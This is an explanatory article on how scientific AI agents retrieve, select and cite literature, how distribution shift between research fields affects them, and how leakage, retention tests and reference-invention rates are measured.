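# Distribution shift in scientific AI agents: how grounding in a field fails and how claims are checked

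## How a scientific agent turns papers into claims

A scientific agent is a language model that works through a research task in steps, using tools such as literature search and code. Given a question, it can find papers, pick out relevant passages, combine their findings, propose a hypothesis and write an answer with citations. Such systems are recent. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers on AI-assisted discovery and found that publication surged between 2023 and 2024 and kept rising in 2025.

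Scientific fields differ in their vocabulary, how much of their literature is free to read, what counts as good evidence, and whether anyone can test an answer quickly. An agent built and tested in one field therefore faces different conditions when used in another. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. It may lead the agent to make mistakes while still writing as fluently as before.

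According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users may trust wrong outputs that sound fluent and confident, and in medicine such errors can have serious consequences. In research, a laboratory can lose months of work on a hypothesis that rests on an irreproducible finding. Papers that repeat the finding also spread the error through the literature, because later agents use them as sources.

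Early AI programs for science worked in ways that people could inspect. DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum (a record of the masses of its fragments). It generated candidate structures and discarded those that didn't match the spectrum, and a chemist could read every rule it used. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents that run on language models, whose behaviour comes from statistical regularities in their training text and whose steps to a conclusion are largely hidden. Observers can still see what the agent does: the queries it sends, the passages it retrieves, the code it runs and the sources it cites.

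### Base model and scaffold

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained language model, such as Google's Gemini or one of OpenAI's GPT models. It takes in text and produces text, and whatever it retains from training is stored in its numerical parameters. The scaffold is the prompts, tool connections and control code around the model. Ríos-García and colleagues describe it as a loop. The scaffold formats a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool request, such as a search query or a few lines of code, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. In ReAct, a common design, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

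*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that authors increasingly prefer "harness" as the name for the whole layer, though some keep "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run starts. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because a running system keeps reassembling those parts, so "scaffold" can refer to both.

The division matters when a team moves an agent to another field. The team can rewrite the prompts and replace a medical database with a geology one, but the base model keeps the same memory, which is detailed only where its training text was detailed.

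Agents also differ in how much of the research cycle they cover. OpenScholar answers questions using the published literature. Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses, and Kosmos reads papers and analyses a dataset. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assistants, which do a part of the work defined by a human, from autonomous partners, which run the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision with minimal intervention.

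### Planning and searching

A scientific agent might be asked whether a drug already sold for another disease could slow liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related task given to Co-Scientist, a Google system that runs on Gemini. *Nature* published the work in May 2026 (Tech Times, *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks*, 2026).

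The agent begins with a plan. Co-Scientist converts the scientist's goal into a configuration that records preferences, constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses, such as novelty and feasibility. A "Supervisor" then queues tasks for several specialised agents, all of which are the same base model with different instructions. Other systems break the question into sub-questions, such as which cells lay down scar tissue in the liver, which enzymes control those cells, and which approved drugs act on those enzymes. The agent has usually retrieved nothing at this point, so the sub-questions come from the user's text and the base model's memory. If that memory lacks the term specialists use, the plan will lack it too, and later steps may not recover the papers that use it.

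Hasib and colleagues treat the choice of problem as an input from outside the workflow, because most current systems depend on researchers to define the problem and judge whether it is worth pursuing. They caution that users who give the system selected papers and assumptions may make it less sensitive to rival hypotheses and overlooked evidence.

Next the agent searches, and here it draws on tools. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, give an unusually full account of this step; *Nature* has since accepted the paper, as the Allen Institute for AI announced in Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). OpenScholar gathers candidate passages by three routes:

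- It searches its own store of 45 million open-access papers, which its developers cut into blocks of 250 words. A retriever turns the question and every block into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar matters lie close together, and returns the 100 nearest blocks.
- The language model writes keywords, and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar returns abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each.
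- A web search, restricted to academic sites, adds ten more results, in full text where the paper is open and as abstracts where it is not.

The second route favours highly cited papers, while the first and third favour fields that publish openly. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist can likewise miss critical earlier work behind paywalls, and that it has access to few negative results. The retriever is a trained model, so it is also exposed to distribution shift. Asai and colleagues trained theirs further on scientific text because off-the-shelf retrievers, they note, often struggle outside their training domain.

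### Selecting and reading

A search can return a thousand passages, far more than the model can use well. OpenScholar passes them to a re-ranker, a second model that takes the question and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than the search, which compares lists of numbers, but it finds connections that the search misses. The scaffold then keeps at most three passages from any one paper and adds citation counts to the score, so popularity affects the selection a second time.

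The re-ranker learned what counts as relevant from another language model's grades rather than from a panel of specialists in each field. Asai and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade passages from 1 to 5 against questions generated from abstracts. They used passages graded 4 or 5 as good examples and those graded 1 or 2 as bad ones, and discarded the 3s. Other agents select material differently. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, PaperQA has a language model reorder the passages and can also follow citations from one paper to the next. *Medea* presents an agent for finding therapies, with a screening step that scores each paper for its topic and type of study, so a clinical trial and an experiment on cells can be scored differently.

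The selected passages now go into the prompt, and the base model writes with them in front of it. This arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). That paper distinguishes parametric memory, which training fixes in the model's parameters, from non-parametric memory, a body of text that the system consults when it answers. People can inspect the text and replace it when the world changes, without retraining the model. Asai and colleagues write the standard procedure as

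$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D)),$$

where $x$ is the question, $D$ the store of papers, $R$ the retriever, $G$ the generating model, $y$ the answer and $C$ its citations. Reading from the inside out: the retriever takes the question and the store and returns passages, and the model takes the question and the passages and returns an answer with citations.

The formula does not require $y$ to come from the passages. $G$ is a base model, and it uses what it learned in training to interpret the passages, fill gaps and connect findings. A sentence about fibrosis in the answer may restate a retrieved passage, repeat something from training, or mix the two, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

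OpenScholar revises its answers because one pass often leaves gaps. The model drafts an answer and then writes up to three comments on it. For the fibrosis question, a comment might say that the draft covers only mice and needs results from human tissue. If a comment calls for missing material, the model also writes a new search query, and the scaffold fetches more passages before the next draft. At the end, the model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. Because the model adds these citations after writing the claims, a cited passage may support a claim but is not its source.

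### From findings to a hypothesis

Suppose the passages describe an enzyme that is overactive in scarred liver and an existing cancer drug that blocks it. The claim that the drug slows fibrosis does not appear in any paper. An agent that proposes it is going beyond its sources, and the retrieved text is not enough to determine whether the claim is right.

Co-Scientist generates many such proposals by building on a summary of the literature, simulating a debate among experts, or chaining together assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they held. A "Reflection" agent then reviews them like a peer reviewer. Its initial review uses no external tools, so it can reject a hypothesis using only the base model's memory. Hypotheses that pass get a fuller review with web search. In another kind of review, the model steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment in text and looks for where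 it would fail. Gottweis and colleagues say this rests on the assumption that leading models may have formed an internal model of science good enough to predict phenomena. That assumption is presumably safer for well-documented biology than for a field with a few hundred papers.

The system ranks hypotheses by tournament. Each starts with a rating of 1200 on the Elo scale, which is used in chess, and gains or loses points in matches where the model compares two hypotheses. For the leading hypotheses, the model makes the comparison by simulating a debate of several turns. The rating reflects how often a hypothesis wins in the model's judgement. Another agent writes new hypotheses from the best ones, and a "Meta-review" agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's prompts for the next round. The base model's parameters never change. At the end, human experts review the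 top-ranked hypotheses and choose which to test in the laboratory.

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an objective and a dataset supplied by a scientist. In the fibrosis case, the dataset might contain measurements of gene activity in scarred and healthy livers. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, some searching the literature and others writing and running analysis code. It stores summaries of the results in a structured record shared by all the tasks, which its developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks. Because Kosmos analyses new data, it can arrive at a claim that no paper contains. It still relies partly on the base model's memory to choose analyses and interpret their results. And because the shared record holds summaries, a mistake in summarising one task can misdirect later cycles.

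### Citations and atomic claims

Finally, the agent writes its answer. In OpenScholar, each citation links part of the answer to a specific passage in an existing paper. In Kosmos, every statement in a report cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a file that contains analysis code and its output. Both kinds of link support grounding, which means basing a claim on identifiable sources or data that a reader can inspect. The reader still has to check the cited passage or notebook, because it may not support the claim.

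To find out, a checker has to know what the claim is, and sentences in scientific prose usually make several at once. Consider: "Vorinostat, a drug already approved for a cancer, reduced fibrosis in human liver organoids without harming the cells." (Organoids are small pieces of tissue that researchers grow in the laboratory.) The sentence contains three atomic claims, an atomic claim being the smallest statement that can be checked alone:

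1. Regulators have approved vorinostat for treating a cancer.
2. Vorinostat reduced fibrosis in human liver organoids.
3. Vorinostat did not harm the cells of human liver organoids at the doses that reduced fibrosis.

A sentence may combine three claims, one that a regulator's record would settle and two that a laboratory study would settle. If the sentence ends with a single citation to the laboratory study, a checker who treats it as one unit must call the whole sentence supported or unsupported, while a checker who splits it can report that two claims have support and one needs another source. Each claim also needs its own context. Nobody can check "It did not harm the cells" without knowing which drug, which cells and what dose.

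Co-Scientist does something close to this with hypotheses. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and evaluates them one by one. It then checks whether a false assumption is fundamental to the hypothesis or an incidental error that a later draft can fix. This last step is needed because splitting loses the connections between statements. All three claims about vorinostat could be true and the drug could still fail in patients. An answer that moves from organoids to patients makes an inference that none of the three claims contains.

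### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers who measure search, citation or claim-checking mostly report the same few quantities. Suppose the store holds 15 papers relevant to the fibrosis question, and an agent returns 10 papers, 6 of them relevant. The agent has 6 hits, 4 false alarms and 9 misses.

Precision is the share of what the agent returned that is relevant: $6/10 = 0.60$. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the agent returned: $6/15 = 0.40$. An agent can raise either at the expense of the other. By returning the whole store it would reach a recall of 1 with a precision near 0, and by returning one safe paper it would reach a precision of 1 with a recall of about 0.07. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

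$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.40}{0.60 + 0.40} = 0.48.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. The agent that returns one safe paper has an ordinary average of about 0.53 but an F1 of 0.125.

The same arithmetic applies to a program that flags unsupported claims. Its precision is the share of flagged claims that lack support, and its recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits a general comparison better than a medical review, where missing the one study that found liver damage may be far worse than reading four irrelevant papers. To measure recall, someone must first establish that there are 15 relevant papers and not 40, and in a field new to the agent's developers, that takes a specialist.

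## Distribution shift and what counts as a new domain

Researchers use two variables to specify what changes in a distribution shift. For a scientific agent, let $x$ be the material it has to judge, such as a claim and the passages it retrieved, and let $y$ be the correct verdict, such as "true" or "false". Then $P(x)$ is how often each kind of material appears, $P(y)$ is how often each verdict is correct, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a verdict is correct given the material. Moving to another field can change any of these.

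### Covariate, prior and concept shift

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose a laboratory trains a model almost entirely on oxides to predict whether a crystal conducts electricity from its structure, then applies it to sulphides. The same physics links structure to conduction in both, so a perfect predictor would work on sulphides without correction. A real model has fitted that link only where it had examples, and it extrapolates elsewhere.

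In prior shift, often called label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of hospitals where disease rates differ but patients with the disease show the same symptoms. In a made-up example, a test is positive for 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a positive result means an 89% chance of having it. In a general practice where 5% have it, the same result means a 30% chance. A system that learned in the clinic and kept reporting 89% would greatly overestimate the risk in the general practice. Anyone who knows the new rate can easily correct the estimate, because the test hasn't changed and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by eight in both places.

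In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy patterns in a chest X-ray, which radiologists might attribute to COVID-19 after 2020 but would earlier have diagnosed as bacterial pneumonia. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls concept shift the most severe form and traces it to changes in diagnostic criteria, guidelines or the definition of an outcome. Research fields differ in a similar way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes EDB-Bio, a benchmark for judging biological hypotheses. To count as supported in EDB-Bio, a drug's effect on a gene needs to be large enough and have an adjusted p-value below 0.05, while a genetic association needs a p-value below $5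 \times 10^{-8}$, so a p-value of 0.001 would meet the first threshold but not the second.

In the clinic example, prior shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, from 89% to 30%. Strict definitions, such as those in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), separate prior shift from concept shift by requiring $P(x)$ to stay fixed in concept shift. For an agent that weighs evidence, the useful distinction is whether the finding has become stronger or weaker evidence, or only the prior odds have changed. Real changes of field seldom involve only one kind of shift. *A Causal Framework* points out that $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ can change together, and that a remedy designed for either change alone then fails.

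### The Ben-David bound

How much damage can a shift do? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an influential answer for classifiers that choose between two labels. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function that gives the right answer for each input. Write $S$ for the source domain, where the classifier learned, and $T$ for the target domain, where someone now uses it. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, the error rates satisfy

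$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong in the old domain.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how far apart the two domains' inputs are, relative to this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs. When it is large, two classifiers can agree almost everywhere in the old domain but often disagree in the new one, and data from the old domain can't be used to tell which of them is right. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better that classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence.

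The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the best single classifier's error rates on the two domains. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, and more training on the old domain won't help. Concept shift tends to raise $\lambda$, while covariate shift raises the divergence.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is higher in the new domain than in the old by at most half the divergence. In the old domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

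If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.29. This is only an upper bound, and the actual error might be 0.06. *Failing Loudly* (2018) observes that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts are harmless.

Nobody outside the laboratory that trained a commercial base model can compute the bound for an agent built on it, because the source error and the divergence both require a sample from the source domain, and the training text is usually secret. It is also unclear whether the source domain would be the text the model first learned from, the tasks used in later training, or the benchmarks used to tune the scaffold. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the remaining term, $\lambda$, non-estimable because it depends on right answers in the new domain, which the team lacks. An agent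 also writes paragraphs and chooses searches, so a team would have to reduce its work to yes-or-no judgements before applying the bound.

Even with full access to the training data, the bound would not be useful for distant fields. A simple classifier can tell medical abstracts from physics abstracts almost without error, which pushes the divergence towards its maximum of 2 for any reasonably rich hypothesis class. The bound includes half the divergence, so its ceiling on the error rate is about 100% before the other terms are added. The bound is still useful for separating performance in the original field, unfamiliar inputs, and conflict between the two fields' right answers. To get an actual error rate, specialists in the new field have to grade a sample of the agent's answers.

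### The parts of a domain

Researchers use "domain" for changes of very different sizes. In *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, Karisani and Ji (2024) use it to mean a topic or genre, such as politics or business. They trained a fact-checking system on one of two sets of 7,900 claims, one political and one miscellaneous, and tested it on both. The part that retrieves evidence and the part that reaches a verdict both did worse on the set the system was not trained on. Both sets contained everyday claims, with the same labels and the same kind of checking. More changes at once between scientific fields, so "domain" here means a field together with its literature, vocabulary, methods and standards of evidence.

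Suppose a team moves an agent from clinical medicine to condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, including magnets and superconductors. Six things change, and they involve more than one kind of distribution shift.

| Part | Clinical medicine | Condensed-matter physics | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible literature | Many trial reports behind paywalls | Most recent papers free as preprints | Covariate |
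| Vocabulary | "Phase" is a stage of drug testing | "Phase" is a state of matter | Covariate for new words, concept for old words with new meanings |
| Kinds of source | Trials, patient cohorts, systematic reviews | Measurements on samples, simulations, theory | Covariate, with some prior shift |
| Standards of evidence | Randomisation, control groups, number of patients | Sample quality, agreement between techniques, fit with theory | Concept |
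| Tools | Trial registries, statistical packages | Crystal databases, quantum simulation codes | Covariate in what the tools return, plus a change in the agent itself |
| Date | Revised treatment guidelines | New materials, withdrawn claims | Any of the three |

The shift in the first row may help the agent. If it can now read full papers instead of abstracts, its answers could improve even though $P(x)$ has changed a great deal.

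When an agent moves to a new field, its confident mistakes are most likely to come from applying the old field's standards of evidence. A medical reader rightly distrusts a trial with three patients. Physicists may accept a careful measurement on three crystals, because good crystals of one compound vary far less than patients do, though they will want another laboratory to repeat it on crystals grown there. A sharp fall in electrical resistance is not enough to establish superconductivity, even when it is statistically beyond doubt, because other effects can make resistance fall. Physicists also check whether the material expels a magnetic field. An agent with medical habits could plausibly justify both rejecting the crystal measurement for its small sample and accepting the superconductivity claim for its p-value.

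The kinds of source matter partly because medicine has an agreed top tier, Cochrane reviews, which collect the trials on a clinical question, grade their quality and draw a conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the gold standard. Condensed-matter physics has review articles but no institution that grades whole bodies of evidence by fixed rules. The share of published claims that hold up also differs between fields and between kinds of source, which is a form of prior shift. An agent that trusts a preprint as much as it trusted a Cochrane review starts with the wrong probability that a claim holds up, and often nobody knows the right one.

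Tools don't fit the scheme well. If the team replaces a trial registry with a crystal database, it changes both the scaffold and the cases, and a drop in performance may come from a faulty connection. The date can change while the agent stays in its field. *A Causal Framework* uses revised treatment protocols as its example of concept shift. A base model trained before the revision still retains the old protocol when a search returns the new one.

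### Harder problems or unfamiliar ones

An agent may also do worse in a new field because the problems there are harder for everyone. *NatureBench*, a benchmark from June 2026, shows how difficult it is to tell the two apart. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, took 90 computational tasks from papers in Nature-family journals published between 2022 and 2025. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It has four hours, a graphics processor if the task needs one, and no web search. It can submit solutions repeatedly, and a hidden program scores each by its relative gap from the published result,

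$$g = \pm\frac{m - m_{\text{published}}}{|m_{\text{published}}|},$$

where $m$ is the agent's score and the sign makes positive values better. An agent matches the paper if $g \ge 0$ and clearly beats it if $g > 0.1$.

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the twelve models tested, matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the differences between domains matter more here. The match rates below are medians over the ten agents that Wang, Cheng and colleagues analysed in detail.

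| Domain | Tasks | Median match rate | Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Cellular omics | 31 | 35.5% | 22.6% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 7.1% |

All ten agents found roughly the same domains easy and hard. The rank correlation between each agent's order and the consensus ranges from 0.71 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order, so the difficulty gradient is unlikely to be specific to one model or scaffold. The agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because there are only six domains and each agent's own results are part of the consensus.

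The agents may share an ordering of domains for several reasons. The tasks in biomedical modelling may be harder for any solver, or the papers there may have set a higher bar, since the score measures distance from a published result. All ten base models may also have learned from similar text with similar gaps. In that case they share a distribution shift, and their agreement doesn't count as ten independent observations. The order also depends on the measure used. Relational reasoning ranks first for matching the paper, but that rate is based on five tasks, and none of the twelve models clearly beat a published result there. By the stricter measure of clearly beating the published result, Claude Opus 4.7 did best in physical modelling.

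Other results from *NatureBench* give mixed evidence on why agents fail. Wang, Cheng and colleagues attributed 45.1% of the runs that fell short to a wrong choice of method and only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. Agents tended to turn scientific problems into ordinary supervised prediction, where a model learns to reproduce known answers. They matched the paper more often when they used its broad family of methods (37.7% of runs) than when they didn't (29.6%). These findings suggest unfamiliarity with the field, but another 24.4% of the failures came from too little time or computing. And when Claude Opus 4.6 received the source paper and instructions to follow its method, it came within 5% of the published result or did better on only 30 of the 90 tasks. It had fully matched the published result on 33 tasks when it chose its own method. So for many tasks, knowing what the specialists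 did was not enough. The benchmark doesn't include human specialists working under the same four-hour limit, which would give a better measure of difficulty.

There is a formal way to divide a drop in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a model that predicts whether people have jobs, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Let $P$ be the old domain and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in each. The method constructs a distribution $S$ over inputs that are common in both domains, and splits the increase in loss as

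$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The terms, from left to right, correspond to three reasons the loss may rise in Maryland. The first is that Maryland has more people of familiar sorts that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, which is difficulty in a strict sense. The second is that the same sort of person has different chances of a job in Maryland, which is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. The third is that Maryland has people of sorts that the model rarely or never saw.

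A team could apply this to an agent without knowing its training text by taking a benchmark from the old field as $P$. But almost no papers could plausibly come from either medicine or physics, so for that pair $S$ would be nearly empty and there would be almost no data for estimating the middle term. Cai and colleagues allow other features in place of the raw inputs. Coarser features, such as the number of independent replications or the effect size, might overlap enough for a comparison, but the comparison would ignore everything else about a paper.

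### Leakage

Leakage is access to the answer during training or testing, which makes a system look more able than it is. It can be mistaken for distribution shift when it affects one field's benchmark more than another's. Suppose an agent would get 80% of questions right in either field without leakage. In the old field, the answers to a quarter of the questions are on the web, and the agent gets 97% of those questions right. It then scores about 84% in the old field and 80% in the new one, an apparent drop of four points even though its ability is the same in both. Leakage in the new field would instead hide a real loss of ability.

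That figure of a quarter comes from a real case. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked research agents as they searched the web while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. They distinguish pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source passage, and pages that contain the question with its answer. Their main test agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA (2022) and about 1% of those in MedXpertQA (2025). Both benchmarks cover medicine, so the difference is not due to the field but to the older benchmark having had longer to spread through exam-preparation sites and forums.

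Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%. On MedMCQA, the agent got 97.5% of questions right when it had found the answer, 84.4% when it had found only pages identifying the benchmark, and 90.2% when it had found no trace of the benchmark. The last score is higher than the second, so the groups of questions evidently differ in difficulty too, and comparing their scores overstates or understates the effect of the leak by an unknown amount. Blocking the source is a cleaner test. When Jung and colleagues blocked access to the reviews containing the answers, factual F1 fell by 0.020 to 0.172, depending on the system.

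*NatureBench* turns off search, but a model released in 2026 may already have been trained on papers from 2022 to 2025, including their results, and outsiders can't check. Leakage can also come from how developers split their own data. In EDB-Bio, the measurement that decides a test case also appears in the training evidence for 0.6% of cases in one domain and 53.2% in another. However, Igoe and colleagues found that removing these cases changed the scores little.

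### Leave-one-domain-out tests and retention

A team that controls some of the training can measure transfer more directly. It trains one model on all the domains and a second on all but one, then tests both on the same cases from the omitted domain. Hard cases are hard for both models, so difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. The team repeats this, leaving out each domain in turn.

Where the models state probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $\theta_i$, which is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one:

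$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \theta_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. If a hypothesis is true with probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is lowest at $p = q$, so a model does best on average by reporting honest probabilities.

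A raw score on the held-out domain is hard to interpret without knowing what was achievable. Retention places it between a floor, the score without any relevant training, and the score with full training:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{held-out score} - \text{floor}}{\text{full score} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose the floor is 0.25, the fully trained model scores 0.18, and the model that never trained on the domain scores 0.215. Then

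$$\text{retention} = \frac{0.215 - 0.25}{0.18 - 0.25} = \frac{-0.035}{-0.07} = 50\%.$$

Half of the benefit of training carried over to a domain the model had not trained on. The minus signs cancel, so the same formula works for measures where higher is better. A held-out score of 0.26 would give about −14%, meaning that training on the other domains made the model worse on this one.

The retention percentage depends heavily on the floor, which here is the score of a constant guess. Igoe and colleagues, who ran such a test on three biological domains, use the untrained base model instead. If that model had scored 0.30 in the example, the same two results would give a retention of 71%. Retention is also unstable when training brings little benefit. With a floor of 0.25, a full score of 0.24 and a held-out score of 0.245, retention is again 50%, but it is based on a difference of only 0.005,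 which could be noise. If test cases leaked into the full training set, the fully trained model looks too good, and the held-out model seems to have lost more than it did.

A held-out field is held out only from the training that the team controls. If the base model was already trained on thousands of physics papers, physics is not new to it, and retention measures how well the added training transfers. The choice of domains also matters, because three branches of biology have far more in common than medicine and condensed-matter physics. Teams that use a closed model through its maker's interface can still run a version of the test on the parts they build, by tuning the prompts and the re-ranker on every field but one and measuring how much of the improvement carries over to the remaining one.

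## Finding and citing the literature of an unfamiliar field

A base model that answers from memory often cites papers that don't exist. An agent with a good search tool invents far fewer, but it can miss real papers that are missing from its index, are behind a paywall, or use terms it didn't search for.

### Why sparse training data produce invented references

Training text mentions some papers thousands of times and others once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models seldom make mistakes on facts that are repeated often, such as Einstein's birthday. A reference is also an arbitrary fact. No rule connects a title to its authors, journal and year, so a model can't work out a reference that wasn't in its training text.

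*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model invents facts, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a sample contains $n$ observations and $N_1$ of them are of things that appear only once, then roughly $N_1/n$ of future observations will be of things the sample missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of structural engineering papers, and 300 of them are of papers mentioned only once. Then about 30% of the citations that engineers write next will be to papers that the training text never mentions. In a field that people discuss constantly online, the figure might be 5%.

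A calibrated model, in the sense of this proof, generates each kind of statement about as often as real text contains it. So about 30% of its structural engineering references should be to papers outside its training text. The model has learned what titles and author lists look like, but it can't tell which of the unseen combinations are real, and nearly all of its attempts will be inventions. Leaving out terms that are small for realistic amounts of data, the bound is

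$$\text{invention rate} \gtrsim \frac{N_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

The approximation assumes that no unseen paper is much easier to guess than the others. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the approximation weakens as the training text grows relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, and eventually becomes uninformative.

A model can avoid the bound only by declining to answer or by being miscalibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated models by training them to concentrate on facts they had learned well, which reduced invention. For references, this would presumably mean citing famous papers more and obscure ones less, which is of limited use to a specialist.

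### Invention rates by field

In *GHOSTCITE* (February 2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 research domains. The models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out between December 2024 and September 2025. All 40 domains are branches of computer science, so the study compares neighbouring specialities rather than distant fields such as medicine and physics.

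Each prompt gave an example paper and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with no option to decline. A program then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted the reference as invented if it found no close match. It counted 50.3% of the 331,809 references as invented. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 were invented. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 28.80% to 80.19% depending on the domain.

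| Domain | Average invention rate |
|---|---|
| Digital libraries | 80.19% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.42% |
| Artificial intelligence | 57.32% |
| Machine learning | 41.92% |
| Computer vision | 33.64% |
| Computational complexity | 32.23% |
| Computation and language | 28.80% |

This order only partly fits the theory. Artificial intelligence has a far larger online literature than computational complexity, yet its rate is much higher. The prompts may partly explain this. Grok 4 invented every reference it gave for artificial intelligence, mostly by combining pieces of the example papers in the prompt. An obscure example would also require a model to find related papers that are just as obscure, so a domain's rate depends partly on the choice of example.

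In half of the runs, Xu and colleagues let the models search the web and also switched on step-by-step reasoning. The two together made no consistent difference. The average was 52.65% without them and 54.78% with them, and GPT-5 got worse, going from 42.54% to 58.97%. But Xu and colleagues reached every model through an outside platform, whose settings may not activate a vendor's full search system, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do search properly.

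The date of the supposed paper mattered more: the invention rate rose from 27.61% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some appeared after a model's training ended. An agent working from memory is therefore least reliable in a young or fast-moving field.

Some published papers cite invented references. Xu and colleagues found that 1.07% of 56,381 papers at eight machine learning and computer security conferences had at least one reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

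Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models without retrieval in fields that are further apart. The rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to training text, because AI researchers post preprints and write blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with small readerships. Every model also did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones.

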